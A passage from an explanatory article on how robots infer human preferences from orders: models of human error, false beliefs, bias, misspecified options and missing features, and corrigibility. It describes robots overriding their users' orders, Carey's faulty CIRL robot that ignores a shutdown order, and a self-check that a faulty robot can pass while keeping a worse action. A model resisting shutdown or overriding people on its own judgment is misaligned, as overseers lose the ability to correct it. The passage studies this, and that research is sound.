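The expected loss is small when $d$ is small, because little is at stake, and small when $d$ is large, because she almost never errs. With $x=\beta d$, the loss is $\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{x}{1+e^{x}}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{x}(x-1)=1$, so the loss is largest at $x\approx1.28$. The second fraction equals $x-1$ there, so the expected loss never exceeds about $0.28/\beta$. With ten actions, the same argument gives a bound of about $1.10/\beta$.

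A person who errs at a fixed rate has no such bound. The table compares a β of 1 with a fixed error rate of 5%.

| Gap between the actions | Chance of a mistake, β = 1 | Expected loss, β = 1 | Expected loss, 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 100 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 4 × 10⁻⁴² | 5.00 |

Now suppose the robot thinks an order is equally likely to harm her by 100 units or to help her by 1, compared with doing nothing. A robot that assumes a β of 1 obeys, because she would practically never give the order if it were harmful. A robot that assumes a 5% error rate expects obeying to be worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100, or −4.05, and overrides. (The bound and this comparison are calculations for illustration with invented numbers, not published results.)

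A lower β barely changes this. By the rule for unequal stakes, the Boltzmann robot obeys at any β above about 0.053, and a person with that β picks the better action only 51% of the time when 1 unit is at stake. The fixed-rate robot obeys only if the error rate is below 1%. Normally distributed errors of judgement, which Benavoli and colleagues use, make high-stakes mistakes even rarer. If the Boltzmann and normal models both give a 27% error rate when the actions differ in value by 1 unit, the chance of a mistake at a difference of 10 units is one in 22,000 with the Boltzmann formula and about one in three billion with normal errors.

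Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, added their 10% chance of a random answer because, they argue, people have a constant probability of error that doesn't fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they don't explain why they chose 10%, and fits the rate to data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, flips each answer with a fixed probability. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) does the same with probabilities of up to 20%, to roughly match an earlier study in which people were wrong 12% to 37% of the time. But overall error rates don't distinguish the two models, because they don't show whether people err less when more is at stake.

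People probably take more care over important choices, but some slips happen regardless of the stakes. A passenger can say "left" when she means "right" on a mountain road as easily as in a car park. A mixture of the two models allows for both kinds of mistake. In the example above, a robot that assumes a β of 1 switches to overriding once it also assumes that more than about 1.5% of orders are random. However, no single order can then outweigh a very confident prior, so a surgeon who deliberately gives an unusual order would have to confirm it. That seems reasonable when the alternative is obeying a slip that could kill someone.

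### False beliefs

A driver tells her car to take a road that has flooded. The car has detected the flood and assigns a 99% probability to her caring about damage to the car. If she cares, the road is worse than the detour by 10 units; if she doesn't, the road is better by 1 because it is shorter. With a β of 1, the model predicts that she would almost never give this order if she cared. The car therefore raises the probability that she doesn't care to 99.4% and drives into the water.

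The more likely explanation is that she doesn't know about the flood, but the standard model excludes this possibility. If the car had given it a 5% chance, the probability it assigned to her not caring would have risen only to 17%, and it would have taken the detour.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models a person who is still noisily rational, but who chooses by the reward she expects given her beliefs about the world, which may be false. The observer infers her beliefs and preferences together. In one example, someone takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. She may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. When forty people wrote explanations of this walk, the three kinds they gave most often were also the three that fitted best in the model.

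A robot can't resolve this ambiguity just by watching, but a robot that takes orders can also speak. If the car tells the driver about the flood and she repeats her order, her not knowing about the flood no longer explains it. But the car would have to consider that she might not know before it knew to tell her, and it can't list everything a driver might be wrong about.

Some false beliefs fade with experience. A new owner may give poor orders for a month while she learns what the car can do. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who infers the preferences of someone still learning to act well. They model the learner either as approaching a Boltzmann-rational policy or as someone whose average regret shrinks towards zero. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible in other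 cases.

### Systematic bias

Random mistakes cancel out over many orders, but a bias pushes every order in the same direction. Suppose a café is 1 unit better for a passenger than a donut shop, but the donut shop looks 1 unit better to her whenever the car nears it. At a β of 1, she orders the car to stop for donuts 73% of the time. A robot that starts with even odds will typically reach odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of donuts after ten orders. From then on, it overrides her when she asks for the café, whereas a robot that always obeyed would take her there 27% of the time.

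Evans and colleagues model this kind of temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kt)$ of its value. With $k=1$ per day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In one test, someone chose donuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, whereas a model without temptation inferred that she preferred donuts. Of 50 people shown the same choices, 54% thought she preferred the café. This shows that many people don't simply infer preference from frequency, although the split is too close to even to say that most people would think she preferred the café.

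A person who expects to be tempted might tell her car in the morning not to stop for donuts, even if she asks it to later. The standard model treats the morning order and the later one as equally good evidence of what she wants. A robot that models temptation would give more weight to the morning order. This assumes that her far-sighted preference is her real one. Evans and colleagues build that assumption into their model, but some people would dispute it.

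### Options she never considered

A car has three driving modes, fast, normal and economy, but its owner has never heard of economy mode. She orders normal. The car thinks it equally likely that she cares about fuel or doesn't, and the modes have these values:

| | Fast | Normal | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares about fuel | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| She doesn't care | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the car knows that she chose between fast and normal, then at β = 1 her order for normal raises its belief that she cares from 50% to 73%. It overrides the order and switches to economy mode, which she would probably have chosen had she known about it. If the car instead assumes that she considered all three modes, it treats her order as a rejection of economy. Its belief that she cares falls to 32%, and it overrides the order by driving fast.

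Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging. They tested five ways a robot could be wrong about a person's options, using simulated people who demonstrated paths through four small grids with lava. In each of 24 trials per condition, the person picked the best path from her own options, and the robot interpreted her choice using a different set. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew her real options.

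| The robot's list of options | Best option known to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Includes extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Includes extra ones | No | 0.23 |
| Both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every condition, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst about 25. In these cases, the person chooses the best of her own bad options, but that choice is the worst on the robot's list, so the robot infers roughly the opposite of what she wants.

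Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since that makes the worst case less likely. This advice doesn't suit the car, because its list is too long and the person doesn't know the best option, as in the fourth row, where extra options did harm on average. For orders, designers may do better to track which functions an owner has used or seen in a menu. If she orders something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can detect that its list is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

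### The same option listed several times

A navigation system offers the motorway and three nearly identical versions of the coast road. The noisy-choice formula treats them as four separate options. If all four are equally good, it predicts that a passenger will choose the motorway 25% of the time, although she is really choosing between two roads.

*LESS is More* tested this prediction with paths around an obstacle. When people had one path on the left and one on the right, 47.5% went left. With two more paths on the right, 41% of 37 people went left, while the Boltzmann formula predicted 23%. The paper's alternative divides each option's exponential by a measure of how many similar options there are:

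$$P(o)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(o))}{\sum_{o'}\text{similarity}(o,o')}$$

Three identical options then share the weight of one. This model predicted 47.5%, which the data didn't rule out.

Duplicates also distort what a robot learns. Suppose the better road is better by 1 unit and β is 1. With two distinct options, an order for either road multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 2.7. If the coast is listed three times, a robot that uses the plain formula multiplies the odds by 4.4 after an order for the motorway, but by only 1.7 after an order for one of the coast listings. A robot that was 70% sure the motorway was better should then obey an order for the coast, but the duplicates lead it to override the order.

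Designers who know which options a person regards as the same can avoid this by merging duplicates. The similarity model requires that knowledge too, and its results against the Boltzmann model were mixed in a test where 12 people guided a robot arm. With a single demonstration and few sampled alternative paths, it gave more consistent inferences in two of the three tasks, but it gave less consistent ones when the researchers pooled everyone's demonstrations.

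### Orders meant to teach

A person who knows that the robot learns from her orders may choose an order for what it teaches. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call such a person pedagogic, and call a person who only pursues her goal literal. In their example, a robot must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed and is as convenient as pavement, a literal person walks on each half the time, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

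Suppose such a person orders the robot to use the pavement, and the robot was undecided about whether grass is forbidden. If the robot assumes she is literal, it becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden. If it assumes she is pedagogic, it becomes certain. A robot that assumes this is often called pragmatic. If she was literal and happened to pick the pavement, the pragmatic robot has learned a rule she did not mean to teach.

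Milli and Dragan prove that when the two partners share a payoff, the pairings always rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. A pragmatic robot with a pedagogic person.
2. A literal robot with a pedagogic person.
3. A literal robot with a literal person.
4. A pragmatic robot with a literal person.

The proof has three steps, each of which changes one partner. First, the pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. Second, a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. Third, the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. It is therefore safer to wrongly assume that someone is literal than to wrongly assume that they are pedagogic.

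They also tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 people, some of whom were told that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's success. Even with the people who were told this, the literal robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately than the pragmatic one, though the difference wasn't significant. Only 70% of them fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one.

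Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot as easier to correct. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds one block, then the robot adds another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

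A literal person who wants A puts her block at the side. If she wants B, either place is fine, so she chooses the side half the time. So a block at the side at most doubles the odds of A, no matter how high a β the robot assumes. If $b$ is the robot's initial belief in A, its new belief can't exceed $2b/(1+b)$. When $b$ is below one third, this is less than one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot adds the side block and completes B. She can't get A either way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible.

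The pragmatic robot models a person who anticipates how a slightly noisy literal robot would respond. This person prefers the side if she wants A and the top if she wants B. As β grows, the probability the pragmatic robot assigns to A after seeing a side block approaches 1, even if that probability was initially very low. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is optimal if every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. The blocks meet both conditions, since a person who wants B loses nothing by choosing the top.

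But this requires a person who is very reliable and knows the convention. If the initial belief in A is 10% and the imagined robot's β is 1, the paper's formulas imply that the pragmatic robot favours A after a side block only if the person's β exceeds about 10. The next table gives the average reward if 10% of people want A, the robot knows this, and everyone is perfectly rational.

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
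|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than 78% of people are pedagogic. Milli and Dragan's 70% is lower, although it comes from a different task. The case for the pragmatic robot depends more on who can correct it. The literal robot always fails people who want A, whatever they do, while anyone who learns the convention can get either shape from the pragmatic robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support this with calculations, not with an experiment on whether people learn the convention.

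If the person could give explicit orders, she would not need the convention here. She could place her own block at the side and then order the robot to do the same. A robot that assumed a high enough β would obey, because that order is right only for A.

### Orders in words

So far we have modeled an order as a choice of one action, but several actions may fit a spoken order. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) has an example with a red block and two blue ones, one plain and one striped. "Put the blue block next to the red one" fits two arrangements, so a robot can comply with the words and still move the wrong block. Raising β doesn't help the robot work out which blue block the speaker meant.

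The robot can learn more by considering the sentences she could have used instead. In this example, a naive speaker picks at random among all the sentences that fit her goal. Eight sentences fit the striped block next to the red one, and seven fit the plain blue block next to the red one, so the ambiguous order leaves the robot almost undecided, with 47% on the striped block and 53% on the plain one. A pedagogical speaker uses only sentences that fit a single goal, so she would say "striped" if she meant the striped block.

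In simulations, an artificial learner restated each goal in different words, and an artificial teacher said whether the learner had understood. An adaptive learner used these answers to pick up the teacher's habits, such as referring to blocks by colour. Communication was worst when the teacher spoke naively and the learner never adapted. A robot could also restate an ambiguous order, which, unlike asking "Are you sure?", would show the person how the robot had understood her.

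To weigh a spoken order against a prior, the robot needs the probability of the sentence under each goal. Ying and colleagues obtain it from a language model. For each possible goal $g$, their program does the following:

1. It works out the best joint plan $\pi_g$ for the human and the robot.
2. It picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key, and leaves out ordinary steps.
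3. It gives these actions to the language model GPT-3, with a few examples of actions and matching requests, and reads off the probability of the sentence $u$ that the human used.

The program then combines the sentence with the actions $a_t$ that follow it:

$$P(g\mid u,a_{1:T})\propto P(g)\,P(u\mid\pi_g)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid\pi_g)$$

The actions follow the noisy-choice formula, and the language model supplies the probability of the sentence. If "Can you pass me the blue key?" is 20 times as probable under one goal as under another, hearing it multiplies the odds of the first goal over the second by 20. The robot doesn't have to list what else she could have said, because the language model already distributes probability over all possible sentences.

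The model treats the human and the robot as a single agent with a shared plan, which keeps the calculation simple but leaves out disagreement between them. It also assumes that the human describes the best plan for her goal, so a person who asks for the blue key because she wrongly believes it opens the red door would mislead it. Mistakes in choosing an action become exponentially less likely as they become more harmful, but this doesn't apply to mistakes in what she says, because the probability of a sentence doesn't depend directly on the harm it could cause.

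### What a fitted β can absorb

A defender of the noisy-choice model can reply that β only has to measure how closely people's orders follow their preferences, not explain why they err, so designers can fit it to biased people as well as to careless ones. Fitting β fully accounts for a bias that shrinks every difference in value by the same factor. For example, a person with a β of 2 who perceives only 30% of each difference gives each order with the same probability as an unbiased person with a β of 0.6. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations suggest that fitting β also helps with some biases that don't shrink all differences equally.

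No single value of β fits a person who errs at the same rate whatever the stakes. Suppose she makes mistakes 5% of the time. If the designers measure β on choices with a gap of 2 units, they get about 1.5, which implies that she would essentially never make a mistake worth 100 units. If they measure it on choices with a gap of 100 units, they get about 0.03, and the robot treats her orders on 2-unit choices as barely better than coin tosses.

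A fitted β can't correct an error about the owner's options either. If the car's model treats her as having rejected economy mode, then for any β above zero, her order for normal mode counts as evidence that she doesn't care about fuel. Changing β affects only the strength of that evidence.

The same is true of a bias strong enough to make her order the worse option most of the time. If β can't be negative, the robot can do no better than ignore her. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* partly avoids this because its β depends on the answer a person chose, so a good answer keeps its full weight even when the question tends to trigger a bias. A quarter of the answers in its data were correct, and the model could still learn from those after the biased ones were discounted. If a person gave in to the bias every time, there would be no correct answers left to learn from.

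Another approach is to model each source of error separately. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with a discount rate, a β and a rate of random choices, because errors left out of a model may be mistaken for preferences. The choices in that paper come from language models, and the approach needs choices varied enough to distinguish the sources of error.

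A richer model that predicts orders better may still be worse at recovering preferences. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example of nine choices. One model makes the observed choices four times as probable as the other does, yet it assigns a probability of 0.125 to the correct preferences behind all nine, compared with 0.148 for the other. (The published proof misprints the second figure, but the claim holds.) Similarly, in their data, a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted people's behaviour much better than either alone but didn't make the robot's inferences more accurate. Designers choosing between models of human error should therefore test whether each one lets the robot recover people's preferences in cases where those preferences are already known.

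## Robots with a wrong picture of what the human values

Even a perfect model of human error doesn't help a robot whose model of a person's values omits something she cares about. Suppose a passenger gets carsick on winding roads, but her car's model of her values includes only travel time. On each trip she chooses between a straight road and a winding one. The time saved by the faster road is worth 1 unit to her, and avoiding the bends is worth 3, so she always orders the straight road, which is the right choice for her even when it is slower.

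If the straight road is faster on six trips out of ten, a person who always orders the straight road orders the faster one 60% of the time. The car infers that she likes to save time but often makes mistakes. A maximum-likelihood car then takes the faster road on every trip, overriding her on four trips out of ten and leaving her 2 units worse off each time. If the straight road were faster on only four trips out of ten, the car would infer that she prefers to arrive late, and would take the slower road even when both roads were straight.

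This passenger is perfectly rational. Theorem 3 shows that the best robot never overrides such a person, provided that her true values are among those the robot considers.

### Missing and extra features in simulation

Milli and colleagues simulated maximum-likelihood robots that see too few or too many features. Compared with a robot that has the right features, one with missing features obeys less, and its autonomy advantage can be negative. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeys more, but its advantage stays positive and still reaches the maximum because it can learn to give those features zero weight.

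The paper doesn't give values for these runs, but we can calculate the long-run rewards from its standard settings, in which ten features matter and always obeying earns a little over 3. Because the features are independent, a robot that sees only some of them still learns the correct relative weights for those it sees. It then picks the best action by those features, and the unseen ones add nothing on average.

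| Features the robot sees | Long-run reward from its own choices | Share of actions that are best under some θ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 100% |
| 8 | 4.2 | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 55% |

A robot that leaves out two of the ten features the human values still does much better than an obedient one. A robot that models only four of them does worse than the obedient one, however long it learns. If the human's orders were more reliable, the robot could leave out fewer features before she would be better off with an obedient one.

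The last column helps explain why extra features make a robot more obedient. Each feature adds ways an order could be the best one, so fewer orders look like mistakes. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of a more complex model. The robot then needs more orders to learn all the weights, which seems an acceptable drawback. However, the extra features in their simulations are unrelated to the relevant ones. In a real home, an irrelevant feature may vary with a relevant one, and the robot can learn to value the wrong one.

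### Obeying first, then checking the model

Since designers can't list everything a person might care about, Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to notice that its model lacks features. It works as follows:

1. The robot obeys every order for the first $B$ rounds. In their experiment, $B$ is ten.
2. For each of these orders, it works out the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ from that order alone, as if it were the first.
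3. It calculates the share of these orders that it would have followed by acting on those estimates:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}_1=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max_a \hat\theta_1(h_i)^{\top}\phi_i(a)=o_i\big\}$$

4. If the share is below $1-\varepsilon$, for some small ε, the robot keeps obeying for good. Otherwise it starts to act on its estimate from all the orders so far.

The test relies on Theorem 4, which shows that a maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order it receives if that order is undominated. If dominated orders are expected to be rare, a robot with the right features should follow nearly every first order, so frequent refusals suggest that features are missing. In the simulations, the robot with this test earned more than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and as much when none were.

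A careless person doesn't set off the alarm as long as the actions she orders by mistake are also undominated. This is a strength of the test, because it separates human error from a missing feature. The test needs the maximum-likelihood estimate because a posterior-mean robot disobeys some first orders even when its model is correct. In the 90% example at β = 0.5, it obeys only 68% of them. Designers could calculate the expected rate and look for departures from it, but the calculation would depend on the prior and on β, which may also be wrong.

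The test can miss serious omissions, though. According to the table, a robot that sees four features would refuse at most about 5% of first orders, since people order dominated actions less often than others. It would follow all ten orders in the trial period at least 60% of the time, and then do worse than an obedient robot. Following the advice to add features makes the test even less likely to detect that one is missing.

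The test doesn't help the carsick passenger. When the two roads differ in speed, each order is optimal under some θ, so the car would follow any first order and treat its model as correct. To detect the error, the car would have to check whether a single θ explains all her orders well, not just whether each order is optimal under some θ.

### A fault that no order can correct

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) asks whether a human can still stop a faulty robot when the error is in the robot's reward function itself. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. Carey changes the supervision game so that the robot's formula for reward may differ from the human's.

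In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and θ is equally likely to be either. The robot knows this prior and learns about θ from the human's orders. But there is a 10% chance that its reward function contains a sign error, which makes the risky action look worth 54 instead of −50 when θ is 1. The robot doesn't know that such an error is possible.

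Suppose the human orders the safe action. If the robot starts on the risky one anyway, the human orders it to shut down. Shutting down is worth 0. The table compares a robot that decides for itself whether to follow the shutdown order with one that must follow it.

| Robot and θ | Chance | Robot decides | Robot must shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Fault, θ = 0 | 5% | 2 | 0 |
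| Fault, θ = 1 | 5% | −50 | 0 |
| Average | | −1.5 | 0.9 |

The 5% of cases with a loss of 50 contribute −2.5 to the average. If the robot decides for itself, the average is −1.05 even when the human gives the best possible orders.

The faulty robot ignores the human's order to shut down even though it considers her reliable. Carey's robots assume that she picks at random less than 1% of the time (a fixed rate, not a Boltzmann one). The robot can learn only about θ from an order, and under the faulty formula the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Continuing is better than shutting down whatever θ is, so no amount of trust in her makes the robot obey.

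Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being right. He proposes enforcing shutdown orders with a small, simple module that would have to work even if the rest of the system contained large errors. Ideally, engineers could rigorously verify its code.

A module that can override the robot's actions isn't enough. A faulty robot may still have incentives to prevent a shutdown order from taking effect, and Carey finds that simple adjustments to its reward don't reliably remove those incentives. He therefore asks for a robot that has no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks this is feasible but leaves the problem unsolved.

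Later work addresses this problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function can meet all the usual requirements for accepting correction across a broad class of problems. The paper instead proposes separate reward terms for safety that take priority over the task. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to construct goals that give an AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown.

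### What Carey's example shows about the theorems

Defenders of the original work can reply that its theorems assume a correct model. A co-author of the post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* writes in a comment on it that, as far as he knows, Hadfield-Menell and the other CIRL researchers never believed their approach solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. He adds that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Carey doesn't dispute the mathematics. He says Theorem 1 fails in his example because the robot's beliefs about θ are wrong and won't converge to the truth.

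The disagreement is about how many of its own possible errors a robot can represent. Suppose the faulty robot gave a 10% chance to its reward function having the wrong sign. Since the human would almost never order a shutdown if the sign were right, her order would raise that chance to over 90%, and the robot would shut down. So designers who anticipate this fault can fix it by making the robot uncertain about the sign. Carey answers that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems will use approximations, which can contain errors that nobody anticipated.

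Carey also objects to Milli and colleagues' trial period. Suppose the robot's software treats two actions, a better one and a worse one, as the same action, and always performs the worse one. If the human orders the better action every time, the robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes its own check and keeps choosing the worse action indefinitely. The robot will therefore never shut down if shutting down is the better action.

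The objection applies to any check that a robot runs on its own record of events. It is weaker if people watch the trial period, because they would see the robot do something other than what they ordered. Milli and colleagues don't include human monitoring, but designers could add it.

### What a low β can mean

Estimating β also provides some warning of a missing feature, because orders that the robot's model can't explain look like noise. If the carsick passenger's car treats it as certain that she wants to save time, it estimates her β at ln(6/4), or about 0.41. But a careless passenger who wants only to save time and has a β of 0.41 would order the faster road as often as she does.

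The car should override the careless passenger but obey the carsick one. If it always takes the faster road, the careless passenger gains 0.4 units per trip compared with having her orders obeyed, and the carsick one loses 0.8. When the car can't tell which passenger it has, it should therefore obey if it assigns a probability of more than one in three to a feature like carsickness. Ordinary joint inference over β and θ leaves out this possibility, so the car overrides the passenger.

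In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model, as Fisac and colleagues do. If β is low under every θ the robot considers, the robot treats this as a sign that its model lacks something. Like Ghosal and colleagues, they fix the length of θ at 1.

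One test used a robot arm that moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand.

| What people tried to do | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | The right θ with a high β, for 10 of 12 people |
| Keep it away from their body (not in the model) | No clear θ, and a very low β |
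| The same, from a different starting position | From some people, a high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep it close to the table | No clear θ from one person, but the right θ from all 12 together |

The last two rows show the two ways the warning can fail. In the third row, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so a feature in the model explained them well and the robot was confident but wrong. In the fourth, the model had the right feature, but most people lowered the cup gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish missing features from a wrong model of how people choose. They also note that a richer model can explain almost any single input, so it takes many varied inputs to reveal that something is missing.

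### Learning less from an order

For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from wasted effort:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would change the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. If height is the only feature the robot knows and someone twists the cup upright, most of her effort seems wasted, and the estimate is low. The robot uses examples recorded earlier to convert the estimate into a probability that its features explain the push. It then changes θ in proportion to this probability, so it learns very little from a push it can't explain.

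Twelve other people corrected the arm at each stage of testing, and in the final study they compared this cautious robot with one that learned fully from every push. In the half of the tasks where the robot's model lacked the feature they had to correct, the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the right behaviour (p = 0.001). In the other half there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unwanted learning from the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it significantly better at understanding or completing the task. That makes sense, because it had only avoided learning something false and still hadn't learned what they wanted.

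Bobu and colleagues suggest several responses to the warning. A robot working with someone on a shared task might stop and ask what she means. One that receives only occasional corrections might discard the input and carry on. A robot that plans with its full posterior automatically falls back on its prior when β is near zero.

When a robot that takes orders falls back on its prior, it overrides the order. This is hard to justify if the warning is correct, because the prior covers the same incomplete list of features. The carsick passenger's car would take the faster road because its designers expected people to value time, even though her orders have just shown that time doesn't explain what she wants.

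But the robot could execute an order it doesn't understand without changing its beliefs about θ. A passenger who orders the car to take the straight road would get it, and the car wouldn't conclude that she likes to arrive late. This seems the better default for an adult's ordinary orders. A child's random orders also produce a low β, so the car needs other evidence about who is giving the order. It should stop or ask if a mistake could be dangerous.

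*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that gives a person more control when the goals it knows explain her input poorly. She steers a simulated arm, and the robot blends her input with its own plan for her most likely goal. The parameter β measures how well that goal explains her input. Her share of control is 1/β when β is above 1, and 100% otherwise. At a β of 4, for example, the robot supplies three quarters of the movement. If no known goal explains what she is doing, the robot can ask for demonstrations and add the new goal to those it knows.

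They also show that the robot can't rely on its belief about her goal for this warning. When someone steered towards a goal that the robot didn't know, its belief in one of the known goals quickly approached 100%, because the probabilities of the known goals must add up to 1, but the β for each known goal stayed low. In their tests with unknown goals, the robot that used β helped more than earlier methods did, and it still did well with known goals. However, a person whose hand shakes badly may also produce a low β, and would then lose help when she needs it most.

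Repeated choices can help the car tell a carsick passenger from a careless one. If the same two roads come up again under the same conditions, the carsick passenger orders the straight one every time, while the careless passenger orders different roads on 48% of pairs of trips. A passenger who always orders the straight road could still be consistently mistaken, so the car may have to ask her.

Recent work aims to improve the questions robots ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β. A value near zero suggests that a person's demonstrations haven't shown how much that feature matters to her, so the robot asks for more demonstrations that address it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of signal to correct the robot's prior and choose which comparisons to show. Both methods start from a given set of features, so they could reveal that the car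 hasn't learned how much its passenger minds winding roads only if its designers had already included bends as a feature.
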